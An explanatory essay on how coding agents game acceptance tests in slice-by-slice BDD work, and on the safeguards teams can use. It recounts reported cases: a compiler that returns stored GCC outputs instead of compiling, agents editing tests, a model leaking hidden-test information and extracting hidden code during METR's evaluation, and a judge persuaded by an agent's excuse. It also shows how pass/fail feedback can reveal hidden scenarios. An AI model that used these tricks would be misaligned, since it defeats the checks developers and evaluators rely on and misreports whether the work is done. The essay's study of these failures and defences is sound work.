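The gap also grew with the size of the task. The abstract reports growth of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives about 27 and applies it to the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, so the figure describes bad runs rather than typical ones. Size also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Still, the worst gap that Zhao and colleagues report is 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines.

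Their explanation is that a larger program has many more places where features meet, while the number of visible tests hardly changes, averaging 53 for the short tasks and 54 for the long ones.

Further rounds of work didn't close the gap, and in several settings it widened. An agent can fix one failing visible test in each round without improving the parts the features ought to share.

### A compiler made of stored answers

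In one run, the choice between versions caused most of the damage. The task was to build a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. At one point Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones.

Later, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Codex's own compiler then calculated a fingerprint of the source code it received and returned the matching result from the table instead of compiling the code. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

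The outer program in this run was AIDE, a search method that several of the same researchers had developed. AIDE chose the table over the real compiler because the table had the higher visible score. A manager who saw only the two test reports would have made the same choice.

In Beck's "fake it," the programmer also starts with a hard-coded answer but expects it to fail the next test. Codex could read all the visible tests at once and hard-code an answer for each, so no later test would force it to write a general solution.

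### Why slices leave room for this

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agents built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One SQL database passed all of its visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. Its separate pieces of code for joining, grouping and filtering each worked alone, but they had no shared record of the columns that a join produced. When a query joined an employees table to a departments table and grouped the rows by a column from the join, the grouping code couldn't find the column.

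The shop's delivery code has the same fault, since it never receives the price after the voucher.

Building in slices makes this kind of failure more likely, because a team tends to write scenarios for the slice it is working on. After 20 features with one scenario each, the shop has 20 scenarios, and its regression suite checks only single features. Those features form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The 21st feature adds 20 more pairs but only one more scenario.

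Most pairs of features don't matter. The delivery charge and the newsletter sign-up will probably never affect each other. People pick out the pairs that matter by thinking about what the features are for, as the shop's developer did when she asked whether the $50 applied before or after a voucher. An agent that makes the smallest change needed to pass the next scenario doesn't need to think about pairs.

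SpecBench can't show that slices cause the problem, because its agents had the whole specification and all the visible tests from the start and could have planned the entire program before writing any of it. The results show only that tests of single features don't reveal whether an agent did that planning.

An obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues tried this with tests at two levels of difficulty, the harder level being comparable to the held-out tests, and got mixed results. On the SQL task the gap fell from 35 points to 9. (The 65-point gap mentioned earlier, for the database that failed on joins, was for a single program.) This task has only 11 held-out tests in the researchers' list, so a fall of 26 points is about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to pass a larger set of tests with conflicting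 requirements for the same code. On several other tasks the gap barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when the agent can build the combination but has had no signal to do so. When the combination is hard to build, adding visible tests can make the results worse.

### A compiler that accepts broken programs

A large test suite of realistic programs can still leave out a whole kind of behavior. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 build a C compiler over two weeks for just under $20,000. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the compiler can build the Linux kernel and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture test suite, a collection of more than 900 demanding C programs. Willison reported that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project,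 reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Zhao and colleagues then ran it on their own compiler task. It passed 97.8 percent of the 46 visible tests and 83.3 percent of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the roughly 50 held-out failures came from 61 tests that contain invalid C. A compiler should reject a program that calls a two-argument function with three arguments or declares the same variable twice in the same scope, but this one compiled such programs without reporting an error. The torture suite checks that correct programs give correct output, but it has no tests that check whether a compiler rejects incorrect ones.

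The 83.3 percent probably overstates how good the compiler is, since 150 of the held-out tests came from the torture suite that the agents had been working toward. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or two-thirds.

Zhao and colleagues present the case as evidence that even careful development under human guidance leaves a gap. Carlini's account doesn't fit that description well, because he says the agents worked "without active human intervention" and that he put most of his own effort into the tests and the environment. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a closely supervised agent would have missed. The two accounts also give different sizes for the compiler, 100,000 lines in one and 186,000 in the other, perhaps because the agents kept adding to it.

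It does support Carlini's warning that the tests must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He wrote new tests as he found mistakes, but apparently none of those tests covered broken programs. The shop's scenarios would have the same gap if every voucher in them were valid. An agent could build a checkout that accepts expired vouchers and still pass every scenario.

### Cheating or falling short?

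Carlini's agents left out error checks that no test required, which wasn't cheating, but Codex clearly did cheat with its table. Both programs have a positive gap, and Zhao and colleagues call it reward hacking in both cases. The shop's four held-out scenarios show how little we can tell about a gap's cause from its size.

| Delivery code | Visible | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free from $60, ignoring the voucher | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
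| $5 for a basket of exactly $40, free for all others | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Free from $50, ignoring the voucher | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Unfinished, and crashes at every checkout | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The program in the second row copies an answer from a scenario. The one in the first row has the same gap but could be a careless guess. An honest programmer could easily write the third. The last has no gap, which is why Zhao and colleagues' remark that a gap of zero means no hacking is true but not very useful. On their compiler task, the runs with no gap were the ones whose compilers didn't work.

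Some of the researchers' own results suggest that inability explains much of the gap. The reference programs show that the held-out tests can be passed, but not that GPT-5.2-Codex can pass them. Weaker models had larger gaps, which we would expect if the features were hard to combine. Results on the compiler task got worse when the agent could see more of what the researchers wanted.

The SQL task suggests the opposite. The specification called for combined queries, but the agents handled these much better once visible tests required them. An agent that can build something and has been told to, but does so only when a visible test checks for it, is working toward the tests rather than the specification, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

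Either way, the owner gets a wrong delivery charge that the visible scenarios don't catch. The difference matters when the owner decides what to do next, because a stronger model may help if the agent wasn't capable enough, but an agent that aims at the tests will also aim at better tests.

Somebody has to look at the code to separate the two. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this for 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents could read and edit the file of visible tests. The researchers withheld 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Language models then judged each solution, software checked for changes to the test files, and a person reviewed whatever either flagged.

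On the 145 problems with clear statements, blatant cheating was again rare. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers on one problem, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so on three. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, though it once altered the testing script. Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on about a fifth of the problems. These give correct answers in many cases without solving the problem, for example by returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. The researchers were unsure how to classify them, since a heuristic can be an honest best effort.

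Held-out tests were an imperfect detector. Across the three agents and all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. On review, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Another three heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every test, including the held-out ones. GPT-5 did better by reading the code. On the clear problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cases, but the researchers didn't review every solution it cleared, and contest programs are much shorter than real codebases.

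Cheating was far more common on nine problems whose tests accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few to give a precise rate, but the pattern makes sense because the agents had hardly any other way to pass some of them.

A shop could create such a problem without noticing. Suppose the team agrees in a meeting that the $50 applies after the voucher and adds "the delivery charge is $5" to the voucher scenario, but doesn't write down the reason. An agent that calculates delivery from the $60 basket will fail the scenario and have no explanation to work from. It might work out the rule, or it might add $5 whenever a customer uses a voucher. The $80 basket with a $10 voucher would then cost $5 too much.

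All three agents in that comparison are now old. Gabor and colleagues also ran models up to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a common setup and found no significant trend in cheating over time. The rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, though they can't rule out that the newer models would cheat on harder problems.

### Rates from training and from newer models

Contest problems leave few ways to cheat, but an agent repairing a real program can also search the project's history, look up the official fix online or change the code that runs the tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, reviewed complete records of a model's work on such repairs, including the commands it ran and the files it opened.

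In 30 percent of these attempts, the model fitted its patch to the visible tests. Those attempts succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for all attempts, possibly because the model tended to fit its patch this way when it was stuck. The model found a copy of the solution in only 4.3 percent of attempts, but 72.3 percent of those succeeded.

The team then trained the model with and without a monitor that read each record and reduced the reward when the model had taken a shortcut. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

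| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Anyone who compared the models by test results alone would choose the one trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer issues by legitimate means. The same monitor both penalized and counted the shortcuts, so the model may have learned some that the monitor doesn't detect. To limit this, the team kept reviewing new attempts and adding patterns to the monitor.

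Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, found the opposite for a different kind of shortcut. It tested models on SWE-bench tasks under standard conditions, where they could access known fixes, and again under stricter conditions. Opus 4.8 at its highest setting passed 91.2 percent in the standard run and 82.0 percent in the strict one. Cursor concluded that reward hacking was far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, though GPT models didn't show the same increase.

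The two findings are compatible because a stronger model is better both at making features work together, which shrinks SpecBench's gap, and at finding answers that were left accessible. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but it reported that its own model had the largest gap on one of the benchmarks and said that people shouldn't rely on that model's standard score there.

### When the tests are hidden but the model looks for them

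Keeping tests from an agent works only if the agent can't get at them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks that take skilled people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. There were more than 100 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

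METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model revealed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

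| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. From other evidence, METR judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

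Scoring every cheating attempt as a failure may also be too harsh, because a model that steals an answer might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR adds that the wording of its tasks and prompts may affect how often models cheat.

The shop's held-out scenarios have the same weakness if the owner keeps them in a folder on the machine where the agent works. An agent that finds the folder can build exactly what the four scenarios require, and the gap will be zero.

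### What keeps people from coding to the examples?

Human programmers have always read the scenarios used to judge their work, and ATDD depends on this. A programmer at the shop could write the $60 program in a minute, but few would. Several things hold people back, and some of them apply to agents too.

A programmer who sat in the meeting knows what the owner is trying to achieve. *The Verification Horizon* notes that the written task for a software repair describes only part of what the maintainers want, which may depend on offline discussions and project conventions. A team can give an agent some of this knowledge by writing down the rule and the reason for it. But the agent behind the $60 program had been given the rule, so knowing a rule doesn't help unless the agent also tries to satisfy it.

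Common sense also stops people from writing absurd programs, such as one that charges for delivery only on a $40 basket. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about shops, so they probably share this restraint more fully than any other. For both people and agents, following a simple rule is also usually easier than faking it, but this no longer holds when the task is hard. Codex built its table of answers after its attempt at a real compiler had stalled at about half of the visible tests.

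A programmer who hardcodes answers to this week's scenarios also expects to have to replace them when next week's scenarios fail, and to explain to colleagues how they got there. A coding agent often starts each session with no memory of the last, so a later session has to fix the problem. Written notes can pass information to that session, but they give an agent no reason to care about what happens after its own session ends.

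Colleagues also read a programmer's code, and a programmer who fakes a feature may lose their trust or the job. Agents have no job to lose, but people can still read their code and object. The Qwen Team analyzed conversations between senior engineers and a coding assistant, using a language model to classify the engineers' replies. After the opening request, 20 percent of the replies were negative, and about a fifth of those concerned a misunderstanding. Nobody sends such replies during a long unattended run. Carlini warns that people who leave agents to work alone can easily take passing tests as proof that the work is finished, and that it rarely is.

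Pay also affects how programmers treat acceptance tests. A salaried programmer usually earns the same whether a scenario passes today or tomorrow, but a contractor who gets paid when the tests pass has more reason to make passing them the goal, and some do. Zhao and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The law began as a remark about monetary policy, so it applies to people as well as coding agents.

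In this respect a coding agent is closer to the contractor. Developers commonly train models for software work by rewarding them when a test suite passes, a signal that the Qwen Team says is widely regarded as the most reliable. This training gives no reward for the parts of a request that no test covers. Trainers can add other incentives, as the Qwen Team did with its monitor, but they have to foresee the shortcut or catch the model taking it.

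None of these studies gave the same tasks to professional programmers, so we can't tell from them how much smaller the gap would be for humans. The closest comparison is the 2008 experiment with Fit tables. Students were told to make the visible tables pass, and their programs still failed about 40 percent of the separate tests. The students probably didn't cheat, but they may have run out of time or misread the request, as agents also do. A visible test can miss both problems.

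## How can scenarios stay informative when the agent aims at them?

A team can limit what the agent may edit or read, vary the examples, test the scenarios themselves, or have somebody else judge the finished work. Each safeguard makes it harder for the agent to fake a pass, but each has drawbacks. Hiding scenarios from the agent also conflicts with BDD, because teams write scenarios partly to tell the builder what the customer wants.

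### Scenarios the agent can't edit

An agent that can rewrite a scenario can pass it by changing the expected result. A team can prevent this by giving the agent read-only copies, or by restoring the original files before the test run used to judge the agent's work. This protection must cover the step definitions as well as the Gherkin.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this by having a language model alter the tests for 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified so that the tests contradicted the written issue. In one version, a single expected result was wrong, as if the shop's rule made delivery free from $50 but a scenario expected a $5 delivery charge on a $60 basket. In the other, two tests required different results for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the written issue, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong,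 so any pass counted as cheating.

When GPT-5 had full access to the tests, it passed 76 percent of the tasks with one wrong expected result and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. The researchers then tried limiting its access.

| The agent's access to the tests | Cheating on the altered tests | Honest work on the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | frequent | good |
| Read only | no more passing by editing, but other workarounds remain | good |
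| None | close to zero | worse |

Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 used a wider range of workarounds. The near-zero cheating rate for hidden tests is partly due to the study's design, since an agent can hardly satisfy a contradiction it hasn't seen. All the models date from 2025 and are now old.

Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On a separate set of 103 contest problems, they cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the SWE-bench issues, which involve much larger programs, a similar change cut it only from 66 to 54 percent.

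Making scenarios read-only adds a small inconvenience. If the shop raises its threshold to $75, a person has to update the $60 scenario because the agent can't. This ensures that somebody notices the change.

### Scenarios the agent can't see

An agent can't fit its code to examples it doesn't know. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that, for code with security requirements, 5.6 to 18.8 percent of the programs that passed every visible test failed at least one hidden test. In one set of 55 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all the visible tests on the first attempt, but five of the programs failed hidden tests. More rounds of feedback would not have helped, because the repair loop had no visible failures to fix.

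*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used hidden checks on a larger scale. Each of its 20 tasks, such as building a spreadsheet program or a payments service, would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Most tasks gave the agent some visible checks and kept stricter ones for the final score. The researchers ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each task and audited the records of all 1,300 runs with help from a language model.

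In 13.8 percent of the runs, the agent took at least one step that looked like an attempt to get around the checks. In 10.2 percent, or 132 runs, it submitted work that clearly relied on a workaround, and none of these runs earned any reward. The rate ranged from 26 percent of runs for GPT-5.5 to 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

These are lower bounds, because the audit could find only attempts that left traces. An undetected workaround would have counted as an honest success. The results also can't be credited to hiding the checks alone, because the researchers had an agent look for ways to cheat on each task before accepting it, restricted what agents could reach while they worked, and had another agent operate some of the finished programs. A single run could cost hundreds of dollars.

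A few tools now offer held-out scenarios to ordinary teams. Sigil's *Dark Factory* describes encrypting the scenarios and decrypting them only in a temporary environment, which the tool then destroys. The documentation for a tool called *scenario* describes a folder that the building agent may not open, and says only people or a separate evaluating agent should write the scenarios in it. Both documents explain a design but give no results. The folder is weak protection if the block fails, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code during its evaluation.

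### StrongDM's software factory

A small team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to a firm's systems, bases its work on scenarios of this kind. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the "software factory" that McCarthy and two colleagues started in July 2025. Its rules forbid people to write or review code. People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents work until the results are good enough.

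The team began with ordinary tests. These helped the agents get further, but the agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true". McCarthy saw that an agent could rewrite a test stored with the code, or write code that passed the test trivially. Fixed tests were also too rigid for the team's products, many of which contain language models and don't give the same output every time.

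The team therefore began using "scenario" to mean a story of somebody using the software from start to finish, which is broader than one Given-When-Then example. It "often" stores these scenarios outside the codebase, so some may still be visible to the agents. A language model judges how each run went. The team also built working copies of six services its software connects to, including Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real ones.

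Instead of asking whether every test passes, the team estimates "satisfaction":

satisfaction = runs that would likely satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

An average like this can hide a serious fault. If the shop runs 20 scenarios ten times each, and the voucher scenario always fails while the others always pass, satisfaction is 190 ÷ 200, or 95 percent, although every customer in that situation pays the wrong amount. The *scenario* tool partly avoids this problem by setting a threshold for each scenario, 80 percent by default, and rejecting the work if any scenario falls below it. Satisfaction suits a shop assistant that answers customers' questions in its own words, but a delivery charge has one correct value, so a plain pass or fail is more useful there.

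Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compared the held-out scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality assurance team. He had seen working demonstrations on a visit in October 2025, but he was surprised that a team would build security software from unreviewed code. He also doubted the economics, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month.

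Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the judge may share the builder's blind spots, since two sessions of one model may misread something in the same way. It also asks who is responsible when software fails and nobody has read the code. In the Hacker News thread *Software factories and the agentic moment*, one commenter pointed out that a mistake in a copied service would carry over into the test results. Another complained that the StrongDM team had published no measurements, and a former customer wrote that he would never recommend StrongDM again.

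The complaint about measurements is fair, because McCarthy's account is self-reported and gives no satisfaction scores, defect counts or comparison with another team. It shows that a team can work this way, but not how good the resulting software is.

### What hiding takes away from the builder

Hidden scenarios can reveal a misunderstanding but can't prevent it. When the shop's developer asked whether the $50 threshold applied before or after a voucher, the answer changed what she would build. If the team had instead put a $60 basket with a $15 voucher in a hidden file, she might have built the wrong thing and learned only that something had failed.

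*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a rough measure of the loss. Its agents worked through a series of change requests for the same program. Two models had clean runs both with and without access to the human-written tests for earlier requests, and they scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher with access. Those tests helped the agents avoid breaking old features, and also revealed names and conventions that later requests assumed.

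A team can try to make up for this by reporting failures, but the reports gradually reveal the scenarios. Contrary to its documentation, Sigil's tool leaves something to reverse-engineer even though it returns only "pass" or "fail" for each hidden step, with a meaningless label. Suppose an agent knows that a hidden basket costs between $41 and $60 in whole dollars and gets free delivery. If the agent submits a program with a threshold of $51, a pass means that the basket costs at least $51, and a fail means that it costs less. Five such reports always identify the basket, just as five answers from the owner were enough to find the threshold, and the scenario is then effectively visible to the agent. In general, *k* yes-or-no reports can distinguish up to 2*ᵏ* possibilities, which is 1,024 after ten reports.

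Less detailed reports reveal hidden tests more slowly. In *BackendForge* (2026), agents building the server side of web applications could request runs of the hidden tests. Each run returned one verdict for the whole suite and, if it failed, the broad stage at which it had failed. This feedback raised the agents' success rate, but the benchmark remained difficult. One agent gave up after its ninth failure, although it had attempts left. A single verdict on hundreds of behaviors gives an agent little help with either cheating or fixing an honest mistake.

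A hidden scenario may also require something that nobody told the builder. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362.

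In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions because of details that didn't matter. For one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct program that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs.

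A hidden scenario at the shop is too narrow if it requires the exact words "Free delivery!" on the bill, and too broad if it checks refunds during the voucher slice. An honest agent would fail either kind and couldn't find out why. Some of the gap between visible and held-out scores may therefore come from unfair scenarios rather than bad code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some hidden tests enforce requirements missing from the description, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

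### Fresh values for the same rule

A team can leave the rule in plain view and change the numbers on each run. The test below tries 20 random baskets:

```python
import random

def test_delivery_rule():
    for _ in range(20):
        price = random.randint(1, 100)
        expected = 0 if price >= 50 else 5
        bill = Basket(price).check_out()
        assert bill.delivery == expected
```

The agent's program with the $60 threshold gets the charge wrong for ten of the 100 prices, from $50 to $59. The chance that all 20 baskets miss those prices is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the test catches the mistake about 88 percent of the time. A program that makes delivery free only above $50 is wrong at one price, $50, and 20 random baskets catch that mistake only about 18 percent of the time. The team should therefore always include $49 and $50 and use random values for the rest.

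An agent that reads this test can copy the line that calculates the expected charge. That does no harm at the shop, because the line matches the shop's rule. But if the tester had written `>` instead of `>=`, the agent would copy the mistake.

The main drawback is that somebody has to express the expected result as a calculation, which is easy for a delivery charge and hard for the order of search results. Teams can sometimes check a weaker statement, such as "adding goods to a basket never raises the delivery charge", but a program that always charges $5 would pass that check.

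Desai and colleagues scored some tasks with inputs that the agents had never seen, but didn't measure how much this contributed. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, also used hidden variants of visible tests. (This is not the *TDAD* of Alonso and colleagues.) Rehan's method produces written instructions for AI agents, such as a customer support agent, instead of ordinary software. The hidden tests reworded a user's request, used an amount exactly at a limit, or changed one condition and checked that the result changed to match.

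### Planting faults to test the scenarios

Mutation testing shows how well the visible scenarios catch wrong programs. The shop's team plants four faults in correct delivery code and runs its three scenarios against each, with the results shown in the table.

| Planted fault | Result of the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| Never charge for delivery | the $40 scenario fails |
| Don't subtract the voucher | the voucher scenario fails |
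| Make delivery free from $60 instead of $50 | all pass |
| Ignore the voucher when setting the delivery charge | all pass |

The scenarios catch two of the four faults. The two they miss are the mistakes in the agent's $60 program, which suggests adding a $50 basket, and adding the line "And the delivery charge is $5" to the voucher scenario. The method needs correct code to start from, so it is more useful for finding weak scenarios in a finished slice than for judging new code.

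The computing time depends on how the scenarios run. Testing 100 faults against a 300-scenario browser suite that takes 50 minutes to run would take more than 80 hours. If the same scenarios called the checkout code directly and took a tenth of a second each, testing all 100 faults would take 50 minutes.

Rehan adapted the method to written instructions. An agent produced plausible faulty versions, such as one that skipped checking a customer's identity, and software confirmed that each fault changed the behavior. The visible tests caught between 86 and 100 percent of the faulty versions. These scores may be too high, because the agent that wrote the tests was given the specification, which included the list of faults.

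### A separate judge

A second model can read the code, inspect the record of the agent's work, or use the finished program. It can detect a $60 threshold that contradicts the published rule even if no scenario tests a $55 basket. On contest problems, Gabor and colleagues found that a model reading the code identified cheating better than held-out tests did.

Judges do worse on larger programs. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to find the cheating in records of runs that had passed the impossible tests. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench issues. In one run, the agent followed an altered test and contradicted the issue, but the judge accepted its explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility".

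A judge that reads the builder's reasons can be persuaded by them, so it may be better to give the judge only the rules, the code and the running program. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this, and the models they used as judges are now old. Every review also uses tokens, and a person has to look into each false alarm.

### A person at the end of each slice

The shop's owner can try a $60 basket with a $15 voucher on the real page, while a programmer reads the code and the step definitions. This is practical because slices are small. The voucher slice changes a few lines, and a programmer who knew the rule would probably see that the code never uses the reduced price to calculate the delivery charge. The owner may also notice a problem that no scenario or rule covers, as Weber did on seeing the grading report.

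None of these studies measures how many faults such a review catches. OpenAI's audits give some idea of the effort careful review takes: at least six engineers reviewed each problem in one audit, and five did in the other. They also show that people notice things agents miss. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers marked 249 tasks as broken and the agent-assisted process marked 200. The largest difference was in tests that checked too little, which the engineers identified in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent.

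Review can also start earlier if the agent can stop and ask. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to flag a faulty task for a person and end the run. On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It works like the red card in Example Mapping, letting the agent raise a contradiction instead of guessing. But someone has to be available to answer, so this doesn't suit long unattended runs.

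### Publish the rules and hold back some examples

A team can keep most of the benefits of BDD by publishing every rule with a few examples, so that the builder knows what the customer wants, and holding back other examples of the same rules. After each slice, the team adds held-out scenarios that combine the new rule with earlier ones. The example below shows how this might look at the shop, with gift cards as a later slice.

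| Slice | Published rule | Visible scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Delivery costs $5, and is free when the customer pays $50 or more for the goods | $40 basket, $5 delivery; $60 basket, free | $49 basket, $5 delivery; $50 basket, free |
| Vouchers | A voucher reduces the price of the goods, and the reduced price decides the delivery charge | $80 basket with a $10 voucher, customer pays $70 and delivery is free | $60 basket with a $15 voucher, $5 delivery; $55 basket with a $5 voucher, free |
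| Gift cards | A gift card pays part of the bill and doesn't reduce the price of the goods | $30 basket with a $20 gift card, $5 delivery | $60 basket with a $20 gift card, free delivery; $60 basket with a $15 voucher and a $20 gift card, $5 delivery |

The published rules determine the result of every hidden scenario here, so an agent that follows them will pass. Before adding a hidden scenario, the team should be able to point to the rules that determine its result. If it can't, it has found a gap in the rules and needs to ask the owner. *BackendForge* automates part of this check with a reviewing agent that rejects any hidden test the visible specification doesn't clearly support. Rehan gives the agent that writes the tests a similar instruction.

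When a held-out scenario fails, the team can show it to the agent, add it to the visible suite and write a new hidden scenario for the same rule. The agent then learns from the failure without seeing the other hidden scenarios. The team has to keep writing new scenarios and checking each one against the rules.

Researchers have tested some parts of this arrangement, mostly as ways to measure agents and not as ways to help a team.

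| Part | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Publish the specification and hold back tests of the same requirements | Zhao and colleagues and Rehan did this, but neither compared it with a team that showed everything |
| Show some tests as well | Seeing tests improved honest work in *ImpossibleBench* and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, while Zhao and colleagues got mixed results from showing more of them |
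| Reject hidden tests that the specification doesn't support | *BackendForge* uses this to keep its tests fair |
| Show failed hidden tests to the agent and replace them | Rehan proposes showing them in real use, but the experiments kept them hidden, and the replacement step is untested |
| Add held-out combinations after each slice | only proposed |

Rehan's experiment comes closest to testing the whole approach. In 12 runs on first versions of four specifications, 11 produced instructions that passed all the visible tests, and these passed 97 percent of the hidden tests on average. Rehan then changed each specification, for example by adding a tool or tightening a policy. Seven of the 12 runs passed all the new visible tests, and these passed 78 percent of the new hidden tests on average. Old behavior mostly survived, with 97 percent of the hidden tests for it still passing. The sample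 is small and has no comparison group, but the visible tests were a worse guide to the hidden test results after the requirements changed, and requirements change constantly in slice-by-slice development.

The shop's team could start by holding out combinations of features that use the same figure. Vouchers, gift cards, refunds and delivery all depend on what the customer pays.
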